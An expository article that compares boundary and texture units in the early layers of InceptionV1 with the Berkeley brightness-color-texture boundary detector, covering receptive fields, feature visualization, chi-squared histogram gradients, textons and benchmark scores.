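# Boundary and Texture Units in the Early Layers of Convolutional Networks, Compared with Classical Multi-Cue Boundary Detection

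## Edges, boundaries, textures and the units of an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list of categories. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers in which small filters slide over the picture and then over the output of earlier filters. Training on labeled photographs sets the numbers in these filters, so engineers don't choose what each one responds to. Still, people can describe in a few words what some filters in the early layers respond to. Boundary units respond where one object ends and another begins, using several cues at once, such as a jump in brightness, a change of color or a change from fine to coarse detail. Texture units respond to a repeated pattern, such as fur, more or less anywhere in the part of the image they cover.

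Computer vision researchers had studied boundaries and textures for decades before anyone described these units. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Local Brightness, Color, and Texture Cues* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) describes a boundary detector that combines these three cues using an explicit procedure. The paper's terms also describe the learned units well.

### What a unit computes

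A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer: a single learned filter that the network applies at every position. At each position the unit multiplies every value in the patch beneath it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero:

response = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The last step is rectification by the function max(0, z), called ReLU. In the first layer, the values x are the red, green and blue intensities of the pixels. In every later layer, they are the responses of units in the previous layer, so an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

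A unit with weights of −1 on the left half of its patch and +1 on the right half, and a bias of zero, responds to a vertical edge only if the bright side is on the right. On a uniform patch the two halves cancel. If the right half is brighter, the total is positive and the unit responds. If the left half is brighter, the total is negative and rectification sets it to zero. A second unit with the signs swapped responds to the opposite edge, and a unit in the next layer that adds the two outputs responds to both edges, because max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|. Without rectification, the two outputs would cancel.

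The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its response at one position. It grows with depth, since a unit in the second layer covers several positions of the first, each of which already covers several pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

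Here kₗ is the width of the filter in step l, and s is the stride, the distance a filter moves between applications. Strides multiply across steps, so a filter of the same width covers more of the image in a deep layer than in a shallow one. After a first filter 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, neighboring outputs lie 2 pixels apart, so a step 3 positions wide adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels. If that step also has a stride of 2, the next step of the same width adds 8.

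The formula gives an upper limit on the size of the receptive field. Pixels near the center have more paths to the unit than pixels at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls off from the center roughly as a Gaussian and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

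### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Researchers have studied these units most closely in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for a contest in classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. It takes a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and applies a ReLU after every convolution. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used it as their main network for studying single units and the weights between them. The following table uses the names from such studies, and its receptive fields come from applying the formula above to the published layout.

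| Layer | Operation | Units | Positions | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then 1×1 convolution | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then the first Inception module | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 pixels |
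| mixed3b | second Inception module | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 pixels |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. An Inception module runs four branches side by side on the same input (a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3, a 5×5, and a pooling step followed by a 1×1) and stacks their outputs. In that order, the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 units in mixed3a, and 128, 192, 96 and 64 in mixed3b. A unit's receptive field depends on its branch; in mixed3a it is 27 pixels wide in the 1×1 branch and 59 in the 5×5 branch.

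By the usual count, the five layers hold 1,056 units. This count includes conv2d1, which Szegedy and colleagues' table lists as a 1×1 "reduce" stage, meant to cut the number of channels before the 3×3 convolution. It leaves out 272 channels in similar reduce stages inside the two modules.

The first layer consists mostly of two kinds of unit. Edge filters respond to a transition between light and dark at one orientation. They are usually Gabor filters, which have a few parallel stripes that fade toward the border of the patch. Color-contrast units respond where a color meets something close to its opposite, such as blue next to yellow. First-layer filters are only 7 pixels wide, which is too small to detect much else. The units of mixed3b, which include the boundary units, cover a much larger area of the image. Olah and colleagues describe some that respond to arcs with a radius of about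 60 pixels, which would look almost straight in a 7-pixel window.

### Edges, boundaries, cues and textures

An edge is an abrupt local change in a low-level image property, such as brightness or color. A boundary is a contour where the image passes from one object or surface to another. Edges are defined by pixel values and boundaries by the contents of the scene, so either can occur without the other.

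A lamp post's shadow on a pavement has an edge, where brightness drops sharply, but this edge is not a boundary because the same pavement continues on both sides. Where a path of fine gravel meets a bed of coarse gravel with the same average gray, the boundary is clearly visible even though average brightness does not change across it. Each stone also has edges, but these do not mark the boundary between path and bed. The Canny detector, a standard method, models a boundary as a step in brightness. Martin and colleagues found that it responds throughout textured regions and misses the border between two textures whose average brightness is nearly equal.

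A cue is one kind of evidence for a boundary, such as a change in brightness, color or texture. A single cue can mislead, which is the reason for combining several. For example, the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred content on the other. They respond to a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background, where the change in detail coincides with a boundary, but also to the text of a watermark, where the level of detail changes and no object ends.

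The polarity of an edge specifies which side is bright, colored or finely textured. A black cat on a white sofa and a white cat on a black sofa have the same outline with opposite polarity. The simple edge unit described earlier depends completely on polarity. A unit must ignore polarity to mark the cat's outline in both pictures.

A texture is a pattern described by its repeated local structure, regardless of where each element lies. Raking gravel moves every stone but leaves the texture the same. Researchers therefore usually describe a texture by statistics, running filters of several orientations and scales over a region and recording how often each response occurs. Average brightness is the crudest such statistic, and the two gravels have the same average brightness but differ in other statistics. Rectification also matters here because the edge unit's weights sum to zero, so its totals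 before rectification average about zero over any large uniform texture. After rectification removes the negative totals, the average rises with the amount of structure that fits the filter.

### Four ways to read a unit

Researchers have to infer what a unit responds to, because units are not labelled. They use four main sources of evidence, and each misses different things.

One way to study a unit is to construct an image that drives it as hard as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that this method separates causes from correlates, since whatever appears in the image is there because it increased the response. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit but looks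 like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore have to add constraints, such as penalizing fine noise or shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, and these also shape the result.

The image also shows an extreme example, and often only one of several things that the unit responds to. For one unit in a later layer, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. A photograph of a spoon with a fur-like texture and color also activated the unit.

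In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people either synthetic images or strongly activating photographs for units throughout InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would excite the unit. People were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was the easy version of the task, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested causal understanding more directly by asking which of two altered versions of an image would excite the unit more. Synthetic images helped substantially compared with no examples, but not compared with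 natural images.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a harder objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They fed the synthetic images for InceptionV1's output classes back through the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic image and real photographs of the same class produced activity about as different as photographs of unrelated classes did. The experiment tested only images for last-layer units, and images for early units with small receptive fields may well produce activity closer to that of real photographs. Still, their advice to use synthetic images for exploring and not for confirming seems right for early units too.

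The second way is to collect photographs that excite the unit. Photographs are at least the kind of input the network was built for, and they can cover the whole range from strong responses to none. But things that appear together in photographs are hard to separate, so if a bird on a branch excites a unit, it may be unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives this example and also warns that the nine strongest images, a common selection, may reflect only one of several features that a unit prefers.

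In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) encountered the correlation problem with a unit in mixed3b: many of its strongest images were clocks, although all the other evidence pointed to curves. They also looked beyond the strongest responses and found that the unit responds in only 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's response, and the group used the results to estimate that full and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of its expected output. They attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit. This is decent support for the curve label, though much less tidy than a page of top images would suggest. The unit's totals before rectification are also useful, because a zero afterward could mean either that the unit was just short of responding or that something in the image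 strongly inhibited it.

Tuning curves, which come from neuroscience, give the experimenter more control. The experimenter draws a set of artificial stimuli that vary in a single property and plots the unit's response against that property. For the high-low frequency detectors, the stimuli had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and the experimenters varied the orientation of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all orientations. The stimuli contain no other objects that could confound the result. But a tuning curve doesn't show how a unit responds to properties the experimenter didn't vary, and drawn stimuli can be very unlike photographs. Some of the curve stimuli that Cammarata and colleagues drew excited their unit 24 standard deviations above its average on real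 images.

The fourth way is to read the weights. Incoming weights show which earlier units excite or inhibit a unit and at which positions, and outgoing weights show which later units use it. This evidence bears directly on mechanism, requires no choice of test images, and leads to predictions that one can check by editing the weights. It is the main evidence on how boundary units combine their cues. But weights are hard to interpret when they connect polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that no one can consider separately. For this sort of reason, Gorton (2024) re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of cleaner components. Published weights in the modules are also usually approximate,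 because they multiply two convolutions together and ignore the ReLU between them. Finally, a large weight matters little if the earlier unit is rarely active, because the later unit receives the weight times the activity.

Olah and colleagues used all four kinds of evidence on curve detectors and added two tests. They rotated natural images and found that as one unit in the family stopped responding, the next began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand and compared its behavior with the original's. They concede that even all this evidence does not rule out a unit also responding to some other, rare stimulus.

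A classifier with both boundary units and texture units could, in principle, recognize a cat by its outline or by its fur. We have to study the behavior of the whole network to learn which of these its answers depend on, and whether the units in its early layers make it favor one.

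## How the Berkeley detector combines brightness, color and texture

The detector that Martin and colleagues built at Berkeley estimates the probability that a boundary passes through each pixel at each of eight orientations. It uses only a small patch around the pixel and has no model of objects. It measures how much brightness, color and texture differ on the two sides of the pixel, then combines these differences into the probability. Martin and colleagues designed the measurements by hand, then fitted the weights that combine them to boundaries that people had drawn.

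### Where brightness steps fall short

The baseline was the Canny detector, which smooths the image slightly and measures how fast brightness changes at each point. It thins the result to narrow lines by keeping only the local maxima. Finally, hysteresis thresholding keeps a weak stretch of edge if it connects to a strong one.

This fails on textures because an edge inside one, such as a stripe on a shirt, is often sharper than the change between the shirt and the wall behind it, so raising the threshold removes the shirt's outline before it removes the stripes. Blurring the image more heavily removes the stripes, but it also turns two equally bright textures into the same flat gray, and the border between them disappears. Martin and colleagues tried several amounts of blur and got the best results from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel, which leaves most texture intact, and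 they found that hysteresis helped only marginally.

They also tested a partial remedy that uses the second moment matrix, a 2 × 2 summary of the brightness changes in a small neighborhood. Its two eigenvalues measure the amount of change along the strongest direction and at right angles to it. At a plain edge one eigenvalue is large and the other small, while in gravel both are large, so a detector can avoid false edges in gravel by requiring a gap between them. But it then misses corners and the border between two kinds of gravel. It also marks false boundaries throughout the sleeve of the striped shirt, because the stripes all run the same way and the gap between the eigenvalues remains large.

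### Comparing two halves of a disc

The Berkeley detector replaces the brightness step with a more general comparison. It draws a disc around the pixel, cuts the disc in half along a diameter, and measures how much the two halves differ, a quantity called the half-disc gradient. A large difference suggests a boundary along the cut. The detector repeats the measurement at eight orientations of the cut. On test images of 240 × 160 pixels, the best disc radius was about 3 pixels for brightness and just under 6 for color and texture.

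Each half is described by a histogram, which records what share of its pixels falls into each of several bins. For two histograms g and h, the difference is

χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ (gᵢ − hᵢ)² / (gᵢ + hᵢ)

Suppose there are three brightness bins (dark, medium and light), and the left half of the disc has shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the right half (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The medium bin contributes nothing because its share is the same in both halves. The dark and light bins each contribute 0.3² / 0.7, or about 0.129. The measure is half the sum of the contributions, so it is also about 0.129. It ranges from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no bin in common.

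Dividing by gᵢ + hᵢ gives more weight to differences in sparsely filled bins. A gap of 0.1 between shares of 0.1 and 0 counts for more than the same gap between 0.6 and 0.5. Swapping g and h does not change the result, so it does not depend on polarity.

Histograms also contain more information than averages. If one half of the disc is uniformly medium gray, (0, 1, 0), and the other is an even mix of dark and light, (0.5, 0, 0.5), their average brightness is the same but χ² is 1, its maximum. The brightness gradient can therefore detect some differences in texture by itself.

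χ² does not account for how far apart the bins are, so two almost identical grays on either side of a bin's edge would count as being as different as black and white. Martin and colleagues solve this problem by smoothing. Each pixel contributes to its own bin and, to a lesser extent, to nearby bins, so similar values produce overlapping histograms. Any two values that are far apart still count as equally different, which roughly matches human judgments of color. The Earth Mover's distance, which measures how far one must move the contents of one histogram to obtain the other, handles nearby values without smoothing but takes much more computation.

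For brightness and color, the detector uses CIELAB, a color space in which small distances correspond roughly to perceived differences. The L\* axis represents brightness, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. The brightness gradient compares 12-bin histograms of L\*. The color gradient compares 25-bin histograms of a\* and b\* separately and adds the two differences. A joint histogram of both color axes performed almost identically in tests but needs 25 times as many bins.

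Martin and colleagues also tried oriented energy, a standard way to detect brightness edges that adds the squared outputs of two filters, one matched to lines and one to steps. They dropped it because the brightness gradient worked better in combination with the other cues, and using both did not improve the results further.

### Textons and the texture gradient

A fine checkerboard and a coarse one have identical brightness histograms because both are half black and half white. To tell them apart, a detector must measure how light and dark are arranged. The Berkeley detector applies 13 small filters at every pixel. Twelve of them form six pairs, one for each orientation. Each pair has a symmetric filter, like a bar, and an antisymmetric one, like a step. The thirteenth filter compares a small central area with its surroundings. The 13 resulting numbers describe the pattern around the pixel.

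Comparing histograms of the 13-number lists directly is impractical. Even three bins per filter would give 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations, and a half-disc contains only about 50 pixels. Most combinations never occur in photographs, so the detector groups the lists that do occur, using k-means clustering. This method starts with k provisional centers, assigns each list to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned lists, and repeats until the centers stop moving. The final centers, called textons, correspond to simple structures such as steps, bars and corners at various levels of contrast.

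Each pixel then receives the label of its nearest texton, and the texture gradient is the χ² difference between the texton histograms of the two half-discs. Counting labels keeps a filter's positive and negative responses from canceling, as rectification does in a network.

The detector can use one shared set of textons computed from a large collection of photographs, or a separate set computed for each image. Martin and colleagues found no important difference in performance, although the shared set needed about twice as many textons. This makes sense because the gradient depends only on whether the two halves contain different mixtures of textons, whatever those textons are. Martin and colleagues used separate sets for convenience, but suggest the shared set for object recognition, which requires comparing textures across images.

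At an ordinary brightness edge, the texture gradient often has two peaks, one on each side of the edge, and a dip at the edge itself. This happens because the filters respond to the edge, so the pixels along it form a narrow band with its own textons. When the disc is centered on the edge, each half contains part of the band and the two texton mixtures are fairly similar. When the disc is slightly to one side, the whole band can fall into one half, which makes the mixtures differ more. Texture-based methods had long produced doubled lines or thin regions along contours for this reason.

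Martin and colleagues remove the double peak by fitting a parabola, ax² + bx + c, to the gradient in a window around each pixel, where x is the distance across the supposed boundary. The window can take in both peaks, so the parabola smooths them into a single hump. They then replace the gradient with

localized value = c · (−2a) / (|b| + ε)

and set the result to zero wherever c is negative or the parabola opens upward. Here c is the smoothed height at the pixel, b is the slope, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, the formula would divide the height by the estimated distance to the top of the hump.

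For example, if a = −0.01 and ε = 0.01, the slope at the top of the hump is zero, and the factor that multiplies c is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. One pixel away, the slope is 0.02 and the factor drops to 0.67, and three pixels away the factor is 0.29. This turns a wide hump into a narrow peak in the right place. The step greatly improved the texture gradient but didn't help the brightness and color gradients, which the final detector uses as they are.

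### From three gradients to one probability

To combine the cues, the detector divides each gradient by its standard deviation, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results to a constant. A logistic function then converts the total into a probability. With B, C and T for the scaled brightness, color and texture gradients, the published model is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.08 + 0.31B + 0.53C + 0.44T

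The standard deviations are 0.13 for brightness, 0.077 for color and 0.063 for texture. If the histograms in the earlier χ² example hold brightness, their difference of 0.129 is about one standard deviation. Putting different values into the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Brightness (B) | Color (C) | Texture (T) | Probability of a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
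| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.39 |

Moderate evidence from all three cues produces a higher boundary probability than very strong evidence from brightness alone, because brightness has the smallest weight. The formula has no bonus for agreement between cues, and six standard deviations of color alone produce a higher probability than two of each cue. Cues that agree do well because their contributions add up, and because two standard deviations in each of three cues is much more common than six in one.

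The contribution of brightness is also limited, because its χ² difference cannot exceed 1, or about 7.7 standard deviations. Even a border between pure black and pure white gets a probability of only 0.33 if the other gradients are zero. These probabilities are low partly because boundaries are rare in the training data, which contained about ten off-boundary samples for every on-boundary one. A probability of 0.33 is still well above the base rate of about 0.09.

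The grayscale version of the detector uses weights of 0.50 for brightness and 0.52 for texture, with an offset of −2.81. The brightness weight is higher than in the color version, presumably because brightness and color often change at the same places, so the color gradient provides some of the same information. The weights therefore describe how useful each cue is given the others and don't rank the cues on their own.

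A close-up of an ear in one of the test images shows how adding the cues works. The brightness gradient locates the outline accurately but also responds to folds inside the ear. The color gradient responds strongly where skin meets its surroundings but is less precise around the earlobe. The texture gradient is also strong but is a few pixels off everywhere. In the combined map, the outline is strong and close to the boundary people drew because the contributions overlap there.

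### Scoring a boundary map

The ground truth was a set of human segmentations of photographs. For *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* (2001), Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues asked volunteers to divide each photograph into segments that represent "things" or "parts of things", and suggested between 2 and 30 segments per image. They found that different people's segmentations of the same photograph were highly consistent, allowing for some people dividing objects more finely. By the time of the 2004 paper, there were 5 to 10 segmentations for each of 1,000 images. Martin and colleagues used 200 images for training and all design decisions, and kept another 100 for the final test.

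Precision is the share of the detector's boundary pixels that are correct, and recall is the share of the human boundary pixels that the detector finds. Suppose people mark 1,000 boundary pixels, the detector marks 1,250, and 750 of these match. Precision is then 750 / 1,250 = 0.6 and recall is 750 / 1,000 = 0.75. Lowering the threshold on the probability usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a detector traces out a curve. The F-measure,

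F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

combines the two at one point on that curve. It is 0.67 in this example. A detector's score is the highest F-measure it reaches at any threshold.

The more familiar false alarm rate would be misleading here because, unlike precision, it depends on the resolution of the image. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels but only about doubles the number on a boundary, so the false alarm rate could fall by as much as half with no improvement in the detector.

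Even people don't trace a contour in exactly the same place, so the benchmark lets a detected pixel match a human pixel up to 1 percent of the image diagonal away, or 2.88 pixels here. It pairs the pixels one to one. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Brightness and Texture* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2002), which presented an earlier version of the detector without color, had allowed small displacements without this pairing, so a doubled line would not have been penalized. The 2004 benchmark counts the extra line as a false positive. It also compares the detector with each person separately. A detection is false only if it matches nobody's boundary, but recall is averaged over all the people, so perfect recall would require finding every boundary that anyone drew.

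When Martin and colleagues compared each person's segmentation with those of the others, the median human score was 0.80. *Using Contours to Detect and Localize Junctions in Natural Images* (Maire, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2008) lists the Berkeley detector at 0.65 on the color versions of the test images and 0.63 on the grayscale versions, against 0.58 for Canny. The second moment detector improved markedly on Canny except at low recall, but both versions of the Berkeley detector outperformed it. All the detectors place boundaries less accurately than people do, which accounts for some of the remaining gap. Their scores rise more steeply than the human score as the permitted distance between matching pixels grows.

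### A linear rule and an explicit measure of texture

One of the two main conclusions Martin and colleagues draw is that a linear combination of the cues is good enough. They had expected a more complicated combination to work better. For example, a strong brightness edge could mean one thing on a smooth wall and another in grass, and a linear sum cannot change the weight of one cue according to the value of another.

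To check, they trained seven classifiers on the same three gradients. These included decision trees, a support vector machine, a version of the logistic model that included products of cues, and a mixture of experts, in which one part of the model sets the weight given to each of several others. The precision-recall curves all crossed near their highest F-measure, so the classifiers performed almost equally well. Adding two more scales for each cue didn't change this.

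The comparison was not equally fair to all seven classifiers. The support vector machine and the mixture of experts were so slow to train that they received only about 20,000 samples, while the logistic model received up to 50 million. The support vector machine also sometimes produced nonsensical results even at its best settings. But the decision trees and the product terms did not have these problems, and the trees could easily have captured the grass-and-wall rule, so the result seems solid, at least for these cues.

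Boundary detection as a whole is still nonlinear, because the sum comes after the histograms, the assignment to textons, the χ² comparison and the localization step, all of which are nonlinear. A weighted sum of raw pixels could not do the same job. Some of the gating that Martin and colleagues looked for may already be in the gradients, since the χ² difference between two halves of a uniform patch of grass is small, however many sharp edges the grass contains.

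Their other conclusion is that a detector for natural images has to measure texture explicitly. The evidence is the grayscale comparison, in which the detector that combines brightness and texture clearly beats Canny and the second moment detector, neither of which can find texture boundaries. Individual images support this explanation. In the image of the striped shirt, the texture gradient finds the edge of the sleeve and ignores the stripes, while the other two detectors respond to the stripes. However, the winning detector also measures brightness differently, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.58 can't be attributed to texture alone.

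### Adding the rest of the image

No detector found the top edge of the same man's shoulder. The pixels there contain no visible change, but the people who marked the image agreed on the boundary because they know what shoulders look like. Martin and colleagues also mention preliminary results suggesting that people who see only small patches do about as well as the detector. If so, much of the gap between 0.65 and 0.80 comes from information outside the patch, and better local measurements would close only part of it.

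A simpler kind of outside information than knowledge of shoulders is whether a contour separates two large regions or ends in the middle of one. Maire and colleagues added this information in a detector called gPb ("globalized probability of boundary"). *Contour detection and hierarchical image segmentation* (Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach further and used the contours to divide the image into a hierarchy of regions.

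The procedure starts with the same brightness, color and texture gradients, each at three scales, and adds the nine results with learned weights. It then links pairs of pixels. The link between two pixels is strong if no strong contour crosses the straight line between them and weak if one does. With W as the matrix of link strengths and D as a diagonal matrix holding the total for each pixel, the next step is to solve

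(D − W) v = λ D v

Each solution v assigns one number to every pixel, so it forms an image. If the pixels were weights connected by springs, with stiffer springs for stronger links, the solutions would be the ways the system can vibrate, and smaller values of λ would correspond to slower vibrations. In a slow vibration, whole regions move together, because moving them apart stretches only the weak springs along their borders. The slowest solution has the same value at every pixel and therefore contains no edges, so gPb uses the next eight. It detects edges in each, divides their strengths by √λ so that the slowest vibrations count most, and adds them up. The final score is a weighted sum of this global signal and the nine local gradients.

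A stray edge inside a patch of grass has little effect on the slow vibrations, because paths around its ends still connect the pixels on its two sides, but a faint contour that forms part of a long border can have a large effect. Fowlkes and Malik likewise found in an earlier study, *How Much Does Globalization Help Segmentation?*, that this kind of grouping suppresses noise and strengthens weak signals across many natural images.

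On the color benchmark, the local part of gPb scored 0.67 by itself, the global part 0.68, and the combination 0.70. Averaged over recall from 0.1 to 0.9, gPb's precision was 10 percent better than the original detector's. The global signal detects the most prominent contours and so makes few mistakes at high thresholds, while the local gradients add the fainter boundaries needed for high recall. On grayscale images, gPb scored 0.68.

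Global grouping accounts for only part of the rise from 0.65 to 0.70, since 0.02 of it came from changes to the local part of the detector. The obvious change there is the use of several scales, which Martin and colleagues had found unhelpful. Their results may have differed because their largest disc was only twice as wide as their smallest, while gPb's is four times as wide. Later detectors that use features from trained networks score higher still. *Richer Convolutional Features* (2017) reports 0.811 on the enlarged version of the benchmark, where people score 0.803.

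### Luminance, color, motion and depth

The Berkeley photographs lack two cues that people and animals have in everyday life, motion and the depth information from having two eyes. Mély, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic comparison between visual cues for boundary detection*, recorded 100 short scenes with a stereo camera while the person holding it was moving. About 60 percent of the frames also contained moving objects, such as pedestrians, cars and zoo animals. Five students marked the boundaries in one frame of each scene, following the Berkeley instructions. In a second round, participants marked every edge they could find, including shadows.

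Mély and colleagues processed each cue with a bank of filters modeled on cells in the early visual system. They used 75 filters for luminance, mostly Gabor filters of different sizes and orientations, and two sets of filters for color. Single-opponent filters compare one color in the center of a patch with its opposite in the surround and respond mainly to surfaces. Double-opponent filters respond to edges between opposite colors. For motion, the filters drifted over time, and for stereo, each filter compared the left and right views at a certain horizontal shift. For a sixth cue, intensity, they applied the Berkeley brightness gradient to raw pixel values.

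They then tested each filter bank in two ways. In the edge-based version, a logistic classifier received the filter outputs at a pixel directly. In the region-based version, the outputs first went through the Berkeley procedure of clustering into 32 textons and comparing half-discs with χ². Both versions start from the same filters, so this is a fairer test than the comparison with Canny of whether texture needs explicit treatment. The table lists the best F-measure for each cue against the object boundaries.

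| Cue | Edge-based | Region-based |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Color, double-opponent | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Color, single-opponent | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Motion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Stereo | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Intensity | – | 0.66 |

The region-based version did better for all five cues that allow a comparison. The margins are only 0.01 to 0.04, with uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.02 on each score, so the consistency across cues is more convincing than any single result. More surprisingly, the region-based version also did better on the second set of markings, which included every edge, for all cues except single-opponent color.

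Mély and colleagues describe motion and stereo as the least informative cues. Stereo clearly is, but the best motion score equals that of single-opponent color. Since the motion filters are drifting versions of the luminance filters, some of that score may reflect patterns of light and dark rather than movement. Neither cue added much to the combination. Mély and colleagues attribute this to their models, which had only one stage of filtering. Such filters cannot measure the true speed of a surface, and they often match the wrong features in the left and right views. It would therefore be premature to conclude that motion and depth are weak evidence for boundaries in general.

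Combining all cues raised the score to 0.72, compared with 0.76 for agreement between people. On the markings of all edges, the combination scored 0.83 and people scored 0.75. This doesn't mean the combination was better than people at finding edges, because a pixel counts as an edge if anyone marked it, and each person marked only some of the many possible edges, which lowers human recall.

Mély and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, version and scale, which gave the combination 63 inputs. They added these one at a time, in an order set by a method that favors inputs with new information, and 28 were enough to reach the best score. Inputs that did well alone did not necessarily enter early, and the fourth to enter ranked only 23rd by itself.

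Double-opponent color is the clearest case of this. It was one of the best cues in isolation, yet most of its classifiers received strong negative weights in the combination. They responded to real boundaries but also strongly to textured surfaces. Used alone, they still scored well because the boundaries stood out enough with a suitable threshold. In the combination, luminance and the other cues already detected the boundaries, so the response to texture was the more useful part of the signal. Subtracting the signal lowered the boundary probability at edges inside grass or foliage. A weighted sum with a negative weight thus produced something close to the gating that Martin and colleagues had looked for in more complex classifiers.

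## Units tuned to repeated texture

The Berkeley detector measures texture by counting textons on each side of a dividing line. InceptionV1 has no counting step, but it learns individual units that respond to a repeated pattern and whose response barely changes when the pattern shifts. These units use only weighted sums, rectification and pooling.

### Texture families in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues sorted the units of the first five layers into informal families. They studied some units in detail and others for a few minutes, and they call many of the families categories of convenience. The label "texture" is therefore weaker than "curve detector", which several kinds of tests support.

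Texture units become a major part of the network in conv2d2. Some respond to hatch textures (fine crossing lines), some to Gabor-like textures (parallel stripes), and others to low-frequency (coarse) or high-frequency (fine) texture. About a quarter of the layer's units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to a field of stripes. A few units respond to one texture on one side of their receptive field and a different texture on the other, so they are sensitive to a simple kind of texture boundary.

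The textures of mixed3a and mixed3b are larger and more varied, and fur is the best-described example. Units that Olah and colleagues call fur precursors appear in mixed3a and respond to hair-like texture. In mixed3b, oriented fur detectors combine these precursors to detect hairs that converge in a particular way, as they do at a parting on someone's head. An oriented fur detector is only partly a texture unit, because its response depends on which way the hairs lean on each side, though not on where each hair lies. Olah and colleagues suspect that this circuit formed largely because ImageNet contains so many dogs.

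The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows synthetic images for the units from mixed3a onward. Its captions describe textures in mixed3a and more complex but still very local textures in mixed3b. Texture detectors also appear much later, in mixed4e, where they respond to things like ice cream, bread and cauliflower.

These pictures can make a unit look more like a texture detector than it is. The procedure maximized a unit's response over the whole picture, which fills the picture with copies of whatever the unit prefers. Even a unit that needs its pattern in one exact place therefore produces a repeating texture. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit in another network that prefers a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left.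 Maximizing that unit's response over the whole picture produces a field of oriented edges without the circular pattern. To tell whether a unit ignores position, one has to look at its response at a single location.

### How a unit comes to ignore position

When a pattern moves across the image, the response of any convolutional unit moves with it. A texture unit's response at a fixed location also stays about the same as the pattern slides past.

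Suppose a filter has striped weights, and a pattern of matching stripes slides beneath it. Let the angle φ be the distance the stripes have moved, with 360° for one full period. The filter's total before rectification is A cos φ, where A depends on the contrast of the stripes. The total is largest when the bright stripes lie on the positive weights. It reaches zero after a quarter of a period and its most negative value after half a period. A second filter, with its stripes a quarter of a period further along, has a total of A sin φ. If we square the two totals and add them, we get

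(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A²

because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. The position of the stripes has dropped out, and only their contrast is left. Neuroscientists call this the energy model. They use it to describe complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to stripes of one orientation and width at any phase (the position of the stripes within their cycle). Simple cells in the same area respond only when the phase is right, much like a single rectified filter. The oriented energy that Martin and colleagues tried and dropped rests on the same sum of squares.

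InceptionV1 doesn't square filter outputs, but adding rectified outputs has a similar effect. For stripes of unit contrast at phase φ, the rectified outputs of a filter and its negative add up to |cos φ|, which is the same for both polarities but still falls to zero twice in every period. Adding the rectified outputs of the quarter-shifted filter and its negative gives |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which varies only between 1 and 1.41. With eight rectified filters at phase steps of 45°, the lowest total is 92 percent of the highest.

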